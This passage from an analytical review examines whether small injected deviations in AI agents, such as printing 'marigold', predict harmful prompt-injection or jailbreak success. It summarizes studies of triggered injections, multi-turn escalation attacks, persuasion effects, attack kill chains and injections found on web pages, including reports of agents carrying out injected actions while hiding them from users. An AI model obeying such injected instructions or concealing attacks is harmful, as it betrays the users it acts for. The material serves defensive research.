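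A small deviation is therefore a stronger warning sign if the attack text that produced it also works on resistant models. If a plain sentence makes a vulnerable agent print "marigold", that is almost no evidence of how a resistant agent would behave. If the text around the request is strong enough to work on a resistant model, a harmful request in the same text has a reasonable chance of working on most others. Someone who finds the injected text can examine it, but a user who sees only the odd word cannot tell the two cases apart.

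### Which harmful request

Agents respond differently to different harmful requests. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) tested injections that stay dormant until a later event, such as a certain message from the user. The study used 896 pairs of injections. Both injections in a pair had the same harmful goal and appeared in the same document, but one gave a direct order and the other made the order wait for a trigger. Seven models then worked as agents in AgentDojo, a public test environment with simulated banking, chat, travel and office tools. An attack counted as a success only if the model called a tool that served the attacker's goal and the call ran, so printing a marker string was not enough.

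The table gives the share of triggered injections that succeeded for four of the models. Each figure rests on roughly 100 attempts.

| Attacker's goal | Where the injection was | Llama-3.1-70B | Grok-4.20 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access bypass | Web page | 75% | 47% | 17% | 15% |
| Credential theft | Web page | 54% | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| Financial fraud | Bank transaction | 42% | 36% | 38% | 25% |
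| Unauthorized action | Bank transaction | 30% | 24% | 23% | 7% |
| Mass phishing | Email or calendar event | 14% | 37% | 34% | 9% |
| Data theft | Email or calendar event | 13% | 22% | 15% | 6% |
| Email interception | Email or calendar event | 6% | 27% | 0% | 1% |
| System manipulation | Shared drive | 0% | 16% | 21% | 11% |
| Resource abuse | Hotel reviews | 0% | 64% | 8% | 41% |

Overall, Llama-3.1-70B obeyed twice as often as GPT-4.1, at 26.1% against 13.1%. But Llama never made the unwanted bookings that count as resource abuse, while GPT-4.1 made them 41% of the time. Across the nine goals, the rank correlation between the two models is about zero, so knowing which harmful requests one obeys does not help predict which ones the other obeys. The two Qwen models in the study obeyed almost no requests except those for access bypass, which they obeyed in 19% and 12% of attempts.

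If obeying one harmful request predicts obeying another this poorly, obeying a harmless instruction is unlikely to be a better predictor of any particular kind of harm. However, each goal in the study involves different tools, and the instruction for it is hidden in a different place. GPT-4.1's 41% might therefore reflect how it treats hotel reviews, or how ordinary a booking looks in a travel task, rather than any judgment about harm.

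The form of the instruction mattered even more than the goal. On average, triggered injections succeeded 16.5% of the time and direct orders 2.4%. Grok-4.20 never obeyed a direct order but obeyed the same orders 34.2% of the time when they were tied to a trigger, with rates from 2.3% to 59.6% depending on the kind of trigger. Szczepaniak and colleagues found a similar gap in nine commercial products, with 30 trials of each type per product. Triggered injections worked in 43% to 83% of trials and direct orders in at most 3%. A tester who planted a direct harmless instruction in Grok's input might well have seen no deviation and wrongly concluded that Grok was safe.

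Attackers sometimes find actions easier to obtain than words. In the earlier competition, indirect injections produced prohibited actions in 36.8% of sessions and prohibited content in 15.9%, the reverse of the order in BrowseSafe++. This is probably because the prohibited content included scams and malicious code, which developers train models to refuse, whereas many prohibited actions look routine. "Marigold" is neither prohibited content nor a prohibited action, so these figures don't show how easily attackers could obtain it. But they suggest that attackers could get an agent to forward a booking email more easily than to write some kinds of text.

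### The right tool, used correctly

An attacker who forces an agent to say a phrase learns nothing from it about the agent's tools. Participants in the 2026 competition didn't need to discover the tools, because the organizers showed them the conversation and told them which action to bring about. An outside attacker would usually have to work this out separately, so *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* treats its results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

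In LLMail-Inject, a public challenge run by Microsoft, participants wrote emails meant to make an AI assistant send a particular message to a particular address. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, sorted about 462,000 submissions by how far each one got between the first stage of the attack and the last. Only 0.814% of submissions in the challenge's first phase and 0.337% in the second succeeded fully.

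Their breakdown of the two phases combined gives the rate at each step:

| Stage reached | Per 10,000 submissions | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant retrieved the email | 9,816 | 98% |
| The email got past the defenses | 4,850 | 49% |
| The assistant called a tool | 170 | 3.5% |
| The right message went to the right address | 72 | 42% |

Hashmi and colleagues also report higher rates of tool calls, 11.11% of submissions in the first phase and 6.31% in the second. The tool-call totals evidently include emails that the defenses caught, so dividing them by the number of emails that got through would overstate how often an attack advanced.

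Attacks failed most often, by far, between getting past the defenses and triggering a tool call. Even among those that got through and triggered a call, about 42% had the wrong content and 16% the wrong address. An attacker who wants "marigold" in a reply doesn't have to get comparable details right.

The researchers also trained a classifier on the first phase to predict which of the emails that passed the defenses would trigger a tool call. On the second phase, it scored 0.053 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The text features associated with success in the first phase were almost useless for predicting it in the second. The classifier scored 0.939 at predicting whether a tool call would use the right address, but most calls did, so guessing "yes" every time would have scored nearly as well.

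LLMail-Inject cannot show whether harmless obedience predicts harmful obedience, because every participant had the same harmful aim. Its rates also include many rough drafts by participants who were still experimenting. It does show how often an attack can fail after an early success. About 98.5% of the emails that passed the defenses achieved nothing further that counted toward the challenge.

### Safeguards after the first success

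A system that let the "marigold" instruction through may still stop a request to forward emails, since filters can treat the two differently. When Chen and colleagues put a detector in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and repeated their attacks, success on state-changing goals fell from 82.13% to 66.67%, while success on answer-only goals fell only from 98.00% to 91.29%. A confirmation step would widen the difference. In the trigger study, tool calls ran as soon as the model made them, so its rates describe agents without a confirmation step.

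Users who read the agent's answer are a less dependable safeguard. The agent still completed the user's task in 182 of the 194 state-changing attacks that succeeded despite the detector. In the competition, the organizers checked separately whether an agent had carried out the harmful action and whether its final response met their criteria, which always included concealing the attack. When Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the action, its response met the criteria 23.7% of the time, compared with about 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In those cases, the user had no odd word or change of language to notice.

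## Whether early compliance makes later compliance more likely

Suppose the travel agent prints "marigold" because of an instruction on one page, and a few minutes later forwards the user's booking emails because of an instruction on another. The third claim is that the first lapse helped cause the second. But the agent may have been easy to steer all along, or the attacker may have tried enough times to succeed. In either case, printing "marigold" had no effect on the second lapse.

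A small deviation could serve as a warning whether it made the next lapse more likely or only revealed a weak agent, but the right response differs. Clearing the conversation and starting again should help in the first case, but in the second it gives the attacker another try at the same weak agent.

The model does not change during a conversation, so early compliance can affect later behavior only through what it leaves in the conversation or in saved files and notes. Researchers can therefore test the causal claim by adding or removing the earlier text and checking whether later behavior changes. Most researchers who have looked into this studied jailbreaks, where the attacker is a user talking to a chatbot.

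### Attacks that start small

In 2024, Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan introduced Crescendo, an attack that opens with harmless questions and gradually steers the conversation toward a forbidden request. An AI model writes each of the attacker's messages based on the chatbot's last reply. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared several such attacks under the same conditions, and Crescendo succeeded against GPT-4o on 74.2% of 159 harmful requests.

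In a classic 1966 psychology experiment, people who had agreed to display a small road-safety sign were much more willing to put up a large one later. In *Foot-In-The-Door* (February 2025), Weng, Jin and colleagues describe an attack named after this effect, which makes about a dozen requests of increasing harmfulness. Averaged over seven models, it succeeded on 94% of requests from one standard set and 91% from another. They attribute this to "self-corruption", in which a model's own mildly harmful answers lower its resistance to worse requests.

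Their design also gave the attacker many chances, with three attempts at each harmful request and an average of 16 messages. When the model refused, the attacker removed the refused message from the conversation and sent a milder one, so the conversation never included the model's earlier refusals.

Reported success rates for this attack also vary widely between studies. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) retested it in *SEMA-Auto* as a baseline for their own attack. The table shows results for GPT-4o on requests from the HarmBench collection, although the studies may have used different versions of the model.

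| Study | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | GPT-4o judged the answer harmful, with three attempts per request | 84% |
| Zhang and colleagues | The attack's own judge said yes, with up to 50 interactions | 86.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three different judges all said yes | 17.6% |
| Feng and colleagues | Any of the first ten replies was harmful, in one attempt | 27.7% |
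| Feng and colleagues | The last reply was harmful, in one attempt | 17.0% |

The fall from 86.8% to 17.6% suggests that many of the "successes" were borderline answers. A model can apparently make a series of small concessions without ever making the large one. Crescendo's success rate fell much less, from 74.2% to 64.8%, when all three judges had to agree.

Both attacks rarely succeed against the strongest recent models. Feng and colleagues found that Crescendo succeeded on 3.8% of HarmBench requests against GPT-6 Astra, and the foot-in-the-door attack on 1.3%. Their own multi-turn attacker, which they trained against that model, succeeded on 38.4%.

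### Weak models and repeated tries

Early compliance can predict later compliance without causing it. In an invented example, half of all agents are weak and obey any injected instruction 80% of the time, while the other half are strong and obey 10% of the time. Obeying one instruction doesn't change an agent's chance of obeying the next. Among agents that obeyed the first instruction, 72% will obey the second, because most of them are weak. Among agents that ignored the first, only 23% will obey the second. Someone who looked only at the records might wrongly conclude that obeying the first instruction had tripled an agent's chance of obeying the second.

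Repeated tries can create the same impression within a single model. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts will succeed at least once 65% of the time. So an attacker who succeeds 65% of the time by sending ten increasingly harmful messages does no better than one who makes the same request in ten new conversations.

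In *AutoAdv* (2025), an automated attacker succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with up to five. *AutoAdv* attributes the increase to the attacker's use of feedback and suggests that long conversations erode a model's defenses. But five independent attempts at 35% would succeed at least once 88% of the time, so repeated attempts could explain the increase without any erosion.

This calculation overstates how much repeated attempts help, because it assumes that every request is equally hard. Suppose the 10% is an average, with half of the requests succeeding 20% of the time and the other half never succeeding. Ten attempts would then succeed on only 45% of requests. Real requests do differ in difficulty. Feng and colleagues' attacker succeeded against GPT-6 Astra on 38.4% of requests with one attempt and, in a separate run, on 74.2% with ten. If every request had been equally hard,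 ten attempts would have succeeded on 99%.

So *AutoAdv*'s 86% success rate may be higher than repetition alone would have achieved. Even then, the extra successes may have come from better attack messages rather than weaker resistance in the model, since the attacker used each reply to rewrite its next message.

*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), an early comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks, found large differences between them but ran each prompt only once. According to the paper, chance could account for part of the difference, though probably not all of it.

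Zhang and colleagues directly tested how much attacks rely on extra tries. They first allowed up to 50 interactions per request, then cut the limit to ten, with at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts. The success rate of ActorBreaker, which can switch approaches when one fails, fell from 64.8% to 30.8% on GPT-4o. Crescendo's rose from 74.2% to 79.3%, while that of the foot-in-the-door attack, scored by its own lenient judge, fell from 86.8% to 79.3%. The two escalating attacks evidently don't depend on dozens of tries, but ten interactions allow several, so repetition may still contribute to their success.

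Some multi-turn attacks succeed so early that prior compliance can explain little of their success. *PsychJail* (2026) trained an attacker model to persuade other models over as many as five turns. Against all four models it tested, the median successful turn was the first, and the mean was between 1.20 and 1.37. The training rewarded early success, which may partly explain these results. *PsychJail* also warns that the later turns of such a conversation mostly come after the model has already complied. Someone reading a transcript of five harmful answers in a row might therefore think the model's resistance weakened gradually, even though the first message was enough to make it comply.

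### Escalating compared with asking again

*Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It tested the same harmful requests on four models using three kinds of attack. The direct attack made each request once. The persistent attack repeated a refused request in slightly different words, up to a fixed number of times. The escalating attack used the foot-in-the-door method. The percentages are the shares of harmful requests that succeeded.

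| Model | Direct | Persistent | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Escalation clearly works better than asking repeatedly. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues conclude that the way an attacker organizes a conversation matters more than its length, and the table supports that. The table is weaker evidence against the idea that attackers succeed through repeated tries, because the persistent attack, which asks repeatedly in one conversation, did worse on every model than two independent tries would have done. On GPT-4o, two independent tries with a 12% chance of success each would succeed 23% of the time, but the persistent attack succeeded only 18% of the time.

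One likely reason is that the requests that failed at first were the harder ones. Another is that the model's earlier refusals were still in the conversation when the attacker asked again. If the escalating attack removed refusals from the conversation, as the original version does, it had an advantage over the persistent attack. A fairer comparison would have been to ask the same question in as many fresh conversations as the escalating attack sent messages. For GPT-4o, ten tries with a 12% success rate each would succeed at least once on 72% of requests if every request were equally hard, and on fewer if they weren't.

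### The Wharton experiments

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, PNAS, 2026) borrowed a simpler design from social psychology. It tested seven principles of persuasion on the reasoning models Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In 126,000 conversations, the researchers asked for help making one of six regulated substances, chosen because the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused.

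One of the principles was commitment, people's tendency to act consistently with what they have already done. In the control condition, the user asked only for the regulated substance. In the treatment condition, the user first made an easier request, asking how to make a related substance, and then asked for the regulated one. Compliance rose from 47% to 83%, the largest increase for any of the seven principles. Overall compliance across the seven rose from 35.3% to 51.3%.

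In the commitment result, something about the earlier exchange made the models more compliant. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the result comes from 18,000 conversations. Repeated tries and differences between models or substances are also implausible explanations, because both conditions used the same models and substances and asked for the regulated substance exactly once. A judge model scored answers as no, partial or full compliance, so the 83% may include some partially compliant answers.

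The team's pilot, *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), found an even larger effect in GPT-4o mini. When a user asked the model to call him a jerk, it complied 19% of the time. When he first got it to call him a bozo, it complied 100% of the time. (The pilot's summary puts the control rate at 10%.) Meincke and colleagues think persuasion generally had smaller effects in the main study because the newer models reason before answering and the request was more serious.

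These results don't establish that compliance itself changed the models' behavior. The earlier exchange also added an answer full of relevant chemistry, which may have made the next answer easier to write. It made the user look more like a chemistry student than a person with one suspicious question. It also supplied a pattern to continue, in which a question about synthesis was followed by a full answer. The control condition had no earlier exchange, so the 36-point difference combines all of these effects.

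Another part of the main study provides a rough check on the chemistry explanation. To test reciprocity, the researchers had the user supply instructions for a related substance and then ask for the regulated one. Compliance was 24% when the user had photographed the instructions for the model and 31% when the user had written them out by hand, both well below the 47% when the user asked the question alone. Relevant chemistry in the user's message didn't make the models more compliant, which suggests that it matters who wrote the earlier answer.

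But those messages were oddly worded, and odd wording may itself make a model more likely to refuse. Differences in neutral wording alone had a large effect in this study. Compliance rates ranged from 19% to 57% across the seven control conditions, which all used requests for the same substances.

In one of the pilot's control conditions, the user first said that the model had unlimited time to help with a task, and the model agreed to do its best. When the user then asked for the insult, the model complied only 13% of the time. So an earlier turn and a general promise to help did not raise compliance as much as an earlier insult did. Calling the user a "jerk" requires no technical knowledge, so the "bozo" exchange can't have helped by supplying information. It may have worked as a commitment, an example to copy, or a sign that this user wanted to be insulted.

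The difference between a commitment and an example may be slight for a language model, since both are text in the conversation, but it matters a great deal for small deviations. "Bozo" is an example of what the user asks for next, while "Marigold" is an example of forwarding emails only in the abstract sense that both come from obeying a web page.

### Removing and reordering turns

If a model's earlier concessions help an attack succeed, removing them should make the attack fail. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by deleting one earlier exchange at a time from successful multi-turn jailbreaks and having the model answer the attacker's final message again. The new answer was safe for 47.1% of the deleted exchanges, and the jailbreak still worked for the rest.

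The 47.1% figure probably overstates how many exchanges were needed. A model can answer the same message differently on a second run, so some jailbreaks would have failed even with nothing removed. He et al. also deleted each request together with its answer, so their test doesn't show whether the jailbreaks depended on the model's compliance or on the attacker's message.

*M2S* (2025) merged multi-turn jailbreaks written by people into single messages, which often worked as well as the originals or better. A model that receives a single message has no earlier turns in which to comply. At least for those attacks, the content of the attacker's messages seems to have been enough without early compliance.

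The order of the messages matters too. In He and colleagues' data, successful attacks typically began with safe messages and became more harmful, while failed ones often turned harmful too soon or stayed harmless too long. With gpt-oss-20b, attacks that were refused in the first two turns rarely succeeded later. One refusal may make the next more likely, the reverse of the foot-in-the-door effect, but the model may just as easily refuse some requests whenever they come up.

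Li, Wulianghai and colleagues asked seven models a series of lead-up questions before a harmful final question. The harmfulness of the lead-up questions rose steadily, stayed low, or varied in no particular order, and the number of questions was the same each time. The table shows the share of final questions that succeeded.

| Model | Rising | Low throughout | Mixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
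| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

The rising order did best or tied for best on every model, and Li, Wulianghai and colleagues take this as support for escalation. Yet on five of the seven models, a few mildly harmful questions that never escalated came within 10 points of it. Only Llama-3 and Gemma-2-9B were much more vulnerable to gradual escalation. The small difference on the other five fits the idea that a model continues whatever kind of conversation it is in.

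With the two Vicuna models, shuffling the order of the questions cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to about a quarter, presumably because a harsh early question drew a refusal that stayed in the conversation. The pace of escalation can matter as much. With Llama-3, schedules with the same number of steps and the same final level of harmfulness succeeded on anywhere from 20% to 96% of questions. Repeated tries alone would not produce differences like these. However, these are all older models, and the rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests only about 50 questions per condition.

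### Jailbreaks that don't last

Feng and colleagues found that models often stop giving harmful answers after giving one, which would be unexpected if compliance built up momentum. They scored each attack by whether any of the first ten replies was harmful and by whether the last reply was. For the foot-in-the-door attack, averaged over five models, 42.4% of HarmBench requests produced a harmful reply among the first ten replies, but only about 32% produced one at the end. In roughly a quarter of the successful jailbreaks, then, the last reply was no longer harmful.

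The loss was far greater for GOAT, an attack in which an AI model chooses among known techniques as the conversation proceeds. GOAT got a harmful reply at some point in the conversation for 63.0% of requests, but at the end for only about 18%. Feng and colleagues suggest that continuing the attack after it succeeds may push a model back toward refusing.

Some of these losses may not be real. A judge that wrongly flags 3% of harmless replies would flag at least one in a series of ten harmless replies 26% of the time, and the conversation would then appear to contain a jailbreak that was later lost. An attacker can also drift off the subject and end with a harmless question, which gets a harmless reply. Even allowing for these errors, the figures fit better with a model that has some chance of giving in at every turn, depending on the latest message and the conversation so far, than with a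 model that keeps complying once it has given in.

### What a cleaner experiment would hold fixed

A better experiment would use the same final request, in the same words, and change only what comes before it. The researchers would write the earlier conversation themselves, or copy it from previous runs, and assign it at random. If they instead waited to see which conversations contained early compliance, they would be selecting weak models and easy requests, as in the example with the two kinds of agent. These are the histories they would need:

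| Before the final request | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A baseline |
| An unrelated exchange of the same length | The effect of a longer conversation |
| A related request that the model refused | The effect of the topic, and of a visible refusal |
| A related request, with the answer in the user's own message | The effect of relevant material |
| A related request, with the same answer as the model's reply | The effect of having complied |

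The comparison between the last two histories matters most because they contain the same information but differ in who appears to have supplied it. The Wharton studies include the first and last histories and a rough version of the fourth.

Every history would also need the same number of tries, each in a fresh conversation, counting any refused messages that the attacker deleted. The same judge would score only the answer to the final request. Researchers should also report results for each request, since an average doesn't show which requests sometimes work and which never do.

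An equivalent test for the travel agent would need one more condition. In some runs, a web page would tell the agent to print "marigold", and in others the user would ask for the word. The agent's reply would contain the same odd word in both cases, but only in the first would it have obeyed a page. If a later page's harmful instruction succeeded more often in the first case, even after the original page was removed from the conversation, that would be good evidence that obeying one page makes an agent more likely to obey another.

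### From chatbots to agents

None of the experiments described here had an agent read a hostile page. The review by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues covers 45 multi-turn attack methods but excludes prompt-injection studies unless they measured a jailbreak. In Guy's SpecterOps tests, each run was a new conversation, so nothing could carry over from one stage to the next.

The effect of repeated attempts is the part of this evidence that transfers most easily to agents, since an attack has another chance to succeed each time an agent opens a poisoned page. Repeated attempts raised the success rate in CAISI's hijacking tests, but by much less than the formula for independent attempts predicts, so the tasks must have differed in difficulty, as with chatbots.

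Escalation is harder through a web page. A chatbot's attacker reads each reply before deciding what to ask next, while the author of a page usually writes everything in advance and may never learn what the agent did. Seeing the replies may matter less than it seems, though. Feng and colleagues also tested SEMA, an earlier attacker that writes all seven of its messages before the conversation begins. It succeeded on 62.9% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4o, compared with 43.4% for Crescendo, which adapts to every reply. But SEMA's messages were still read one at a time, and the model answered each one. The author of a hotel page can't count on the agent opening a second page, let alone opening pages in the right order.

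The source of the request also matters. A chatbot is supposed to do what its user asks, within limits, so each small concession in a jailbreak before the last is ordinary helpfulness. An agent isn't supposed to follow any instructions on a hotel page. Printing "marigold" is therefore already the kind of failure the attacker needs, and escalation may add less. For the same reason, the Wharton result could understate or overstate what would happen when the requests come from a web page.

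An agent's records can also look like escalation when none occurred. After the agent prints "marigold", the page with that instruction is usually still in the conversation. If the agent later forwards the user's emails, the cause may be another instruction on that page rather than the earlier compliance. The triggered injections that Szczepaniak and colleagues tested, for example, needed no earlier compliance.

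The one clear case in which an agent's early compliance leads to more compliance involves saved notes. In Greshake and colleagues' pirate-accent demonstration, resetting the assistant did not end the attack because part of the attack survived in the notes. A defender who sees an agent print a strange word should therefore check what else the agent has written down before restarting it.

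## Whether attackers test an agent before they attack it

Perhaps "marigold" was a test injection, and whoever wrote the hotel page planned to go after the booking emails if the travel agent obeyed. If the fourth claim is right and attackers usually test an agent first, a strange word gives the user time to act. Experiments on agents can't confirm or refute that claim, because it is about how attackers behave.

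One practical problem with the claim is that "Marigold" appears on the user's screen, where whoever wrote the hotel page can't see it. The writer would learn the result only if the agent posted its replies publicly, or if the injected text made the agent do something the writer could detect, such as requesting a web address the writer controlled. An attacker with ordinary customer access to the same agent can see its replies in their own session, so they don't need to run the test in somebody else's.

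### Three kinds of reconnaissance

In security, reconnaissance means gathering information about a system in order to attack it. When the target is an agent, the word can refer to three activities, which leave different traces:

| Activity | Example | What the target's defenders might see |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the target | A web page asks the agent for a marker string | The marker string |
| Rehearsing in private | The attacker tries the injection on their own copy of the agent | Nothing |
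| Exploring from inside | The injected text has the agent list the files and tools it can reach | Searches nobody requested, during the attack itself |

A small deviation is an advance warning only if attackers test the target itself.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalog of attacks on AI systems kept by a US research nonprofit, makes similar divisions. "Reconnaissance" means gathering information for planning, "attack staging" means preparing the attack, sometimes offline, and "discovery" means exploring a system that the attacker has already entered. The catalog also has an entry called *Verify Attack*, which describes how an attacker can check that an attack works by querying the model or using an offline copy, then strike when they choose. One check may be enough for many devices that run the same model. According to the entry, defenders may struggle to notice the check because it takes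 very few queries, or none with an offline copy.

### Exploring after the break-in

In conventional accounts of hacking, reconnaissance comes before the break-in. Brodt and colleagues place it third in their kill chain, after injection and jailbreaking. The injected text instructs the model to report what files, tools and storage it can reach, which helps an attacker who plants text on a website without knowing which application will read it. The remaining stages are persistence (saving instructions where they will outlast the session), command and control (fetching new orders from the attacker), lateral movement (spreading to other programs or users) and the final harmful action.

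Brodt and colleagues call reconnaissance "not a mandatory step" because many attackers know their target and write the whole sequence in advance. Their data support this. They reviewed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, and their table lists reconnaissance for only one, a demonstration from August 2024.

The paper gives inconsistent counts of how many of the 36 attacks passed through four or more stages. The abstract gives 21 and the introduction 15, but the table of individual attacks adds up to 22: none of the three from 2023, seven of the twelve from 2024, and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and early 2026. The introduction evidently counts only the attacks from 2025 and early 2026. The abstract's figure may come from a passage that lists two five-stage attacks for 2024, while the table lists three.

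This doesn't show how often attackers test a target beforehand, because the kill chain has no stage for testing, but it does show that an elaborate attack can be carried out without exploring the target first. If the travel agent suddenly lists its own tools, the user should assume that an attack is already under way.

### Harmless questions to open servers

The clearest record of suspected attackers starting with harmless questions comes from GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy servers to study internet scanning. Starting on December 28, 2025, two internet addresses opened 80,469 sessions over eleven days with decoys set up to look like language model servers. The sessions targeted more than 73 models, and the most common messages were "hi" and a question about the number of US states. GreyNoise thinks the aim was to find out which models would answer without setting off an alarm. Both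 addresses had previously been used to exploit software flaws, more than 200 in all, and GreyNoise concluded that a professional attacker was building a list of targets. IT Brew (2026) reports that such a list could help attackers steal computing power or restricted information.

GreyNoise's findings are good evidence that somebody with hostile intentions tests before acting. However, the question about US states tested whether strangers could use the server, not whether an agent would obey a web page. The model isn't deviating from its normal behavior when it answers. GreyNoise also did not observe an attack, but used the addresses' history to infer that one was coming.

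A second campaign in the same data looks more like a test injection. Someone tried to trick servers into sending a web request to an address the tester controlled, where its arrival would confirm that the trick had worked. The request itself does little harm, as with "marigold", but here the tester can see the result. GreyNoise judged that the testers were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters, though the campaign's scale made it wonder how scrupulous they were.

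Zenity Labs, which studied similar scanning, also notes that innocent researchers use the same techniques. It leaned toward a malicious explanation because of the volume of requests and because other security services had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses. Even malicious scanning often isn't followed by an attack, because attackers who scan indiscriminately probe many machines that don't have what they are looking for. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), for example, describes scanners looking for AI assistants' configuration files and for servers that supply agents with tools, on a machine that had neither.

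Evidence from Lakera, which sells protection for AI applications, bears more directly on agents. The company reports that a "meaningful share" of the attacks it saw in one 30-day period in late 2025 were exploratory probes, such as abrupt changes of role, contradictory instructions and requests with no obvious harmful purpose. It interprets these as reconnaissance to find where a model's safeguards fail. That is plausible, but Lakera gives no figure for the share and does not connect any probe to a later attack. Its data also combine customers' traffic with a game in which people try to break AI agents, and players would probe the agents whether or not real attackers do.

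The attackers' most common goal in Lakera's data was to extract the system prompt, which often describes an agent's tools and rules. An agent that recites its instructions unasked is therefore revealing information an attacker can use, which is more worrying than an odd word in its output.

### What web pages ask agents to do

Several groups have searched the web for injections. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases, then checked the matches. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. Adding two other sources brought the total to 15,387 injections, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. Several of the commonest templates ask for small deviations:

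| What the text asks for | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Some random numbers | 3,504 | 373 |
| A story on a given subject | 1,463 | 2 |
| A fixed string, repeated without end | 1,023 | 1,018 |
| An editorial on a given subject | 998 | 12 |
| A fixed string | 550 | 1 |

Forced phrases are thus fairly common among the injections on the web, but the people who write them mostly don't appear to be preparing a theft. In the crawl data, 80.6% of the injections came from the site's own operator. Khodayari and colleagues count roughly 4,000 injections meant to protect a site's content and 3,000 meant to identify AI bots, against about 1,500 meant to manipulate somebody's reputation. A site owner who wants to know whether a visitor is a bot has a good reason to inject a request for odd output, which is a test with a defensive purpose. If a web page makes the travel agent print a strange word,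 a bot check or a protest against AI companies is probably a better guess than a test before a theft.

In April 2026, Google published a similar search of a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. Google searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to sort the matches, and had people review the results. Many injections were pranks, such as hidden text telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Others tried to get the site's business recommended, add context to summaries or keep AI agents away. One led agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number aimed at stealing data and several that would delete the user's files. Most of the people who wrote the injections seemed to be experimenting or joking, and Google saw little of the sophistication found in published research.

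Google repeated the search on several snapshots of the archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. This figure is hard to interpret without the underlying counts, because chance could easily produce a rise from 50 cases to 66 but is unlikely to produce one from 5,000 to 6,600. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of each snapshot. If injections were equally common in both, a snapshot of 3 billion pages would contain about 50% more of them than one of 2 billion. The archive also leaves out most social media.

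*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes a more serious threat, with attackers already using injections in real attacks. The most common aim in the team's data was irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by data destruction (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). One page contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, and another contained instructions to produce the word "cabbage" five million times.

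The two companies may disagree less about what is on the web than about how to label it. Unit 42 grades an injection by the harm it would do if it worked, so it rates even a crude command to delete a database as critical. Google found similar commands and thought they were unlikely to succeed. Unit 42 doesn't give the number of cases behind its percentages. One of its most elaborate finds was a scam advertisement written to fool AI reviewers, but it says it knows of no confirmed success against a working ad-checking system.

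### Why two rising trends don't connect

A rise in both harmless and malicious injections does not by itself show that people start with pranks, learn that agents obey, and move on to theft. In an invented example, 1,000 sites have harmless injections in November and 100 have malicious ones. By February the numbers are 1,320 and 132. All 32 additional malicious sites might belong to people who began with a prank. But the totals would be the same if 320 new pranksters and 32 new thieves had arrived separately and none of them had ever done both.

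Both trends could easily have a common cause. As more people use agents to browse, pranksters have a larger audience and thieves have more potential victims. Publicity about prompt injection would also encourage both groups. Google's report doesn't establish that pranks increased, because its 32% figure applies only to the malicious category.

Copying can also make injections look like coordinated testing. Nearly all known injections come from 54 templates, so many site owners have evidently reused text, perhaps from a blog post or software. Khodayari and colleagues found a request for a fixed string 550 times on one host, but this is better understood as one decision by one operator than as 550 tests. A page may also stay online for years, so a prank can appear in every archived snapshot even if nobody has touched it since.

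### Attackers who have no need to test

A thief who publishes a poisoned page can often skip the test for economic reasons. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p, gains the attacker G if it works and costs L if it fails. Attacking without a test is worthwhile whenever:

p × G > (1 − p) × L

L is close to zero for a page that costs almost nothing to put up and that nobody traces, so the attack pays even if it rarely works. The thief might as well put the harmful instruction on the page from the start. The scam advertisement that Unit 42 found included 24 injections disguised in different ways, so its author didn't need to learn in advance which one would work.

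Testing makes more sense against a single valuable target, where a failed attack would alert the defenders and make L large. But a test on the target can alert them too. An attacker who knows which product the victim uses can usually buy access to it, or download the model if its developer has released it. Guy's attack on his SpecterOps agent shows that such a rehearsal can involve hundreds of failures that no victim sees. A private copy may differ from the target in its tools and system prompt. Still, the results of the public red-teaming competition suggest that an attack refined on a resistant model has a fair chance of working on others.

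The finished attack may also cause no noticeable change in the agent's behavior. The competition required participants to hide the attack from the user, and an injection that waits for a later trigger has no visible effect until then.

An attacker may even gather information about an agent without making it do anything. *ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who can read a user's earlier, innocent conversation with an agent but cannot change it. The attacker picks out a detail, such as a failed transfer, and writes a single injection that presents the harmful action as a way of dealing with it. On AgentDojo, the test environment that Szczepaniak and colleagues also used, this attack succeeded in 33.8% of attempts against Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 20.3% for the benchmark's standard attack.

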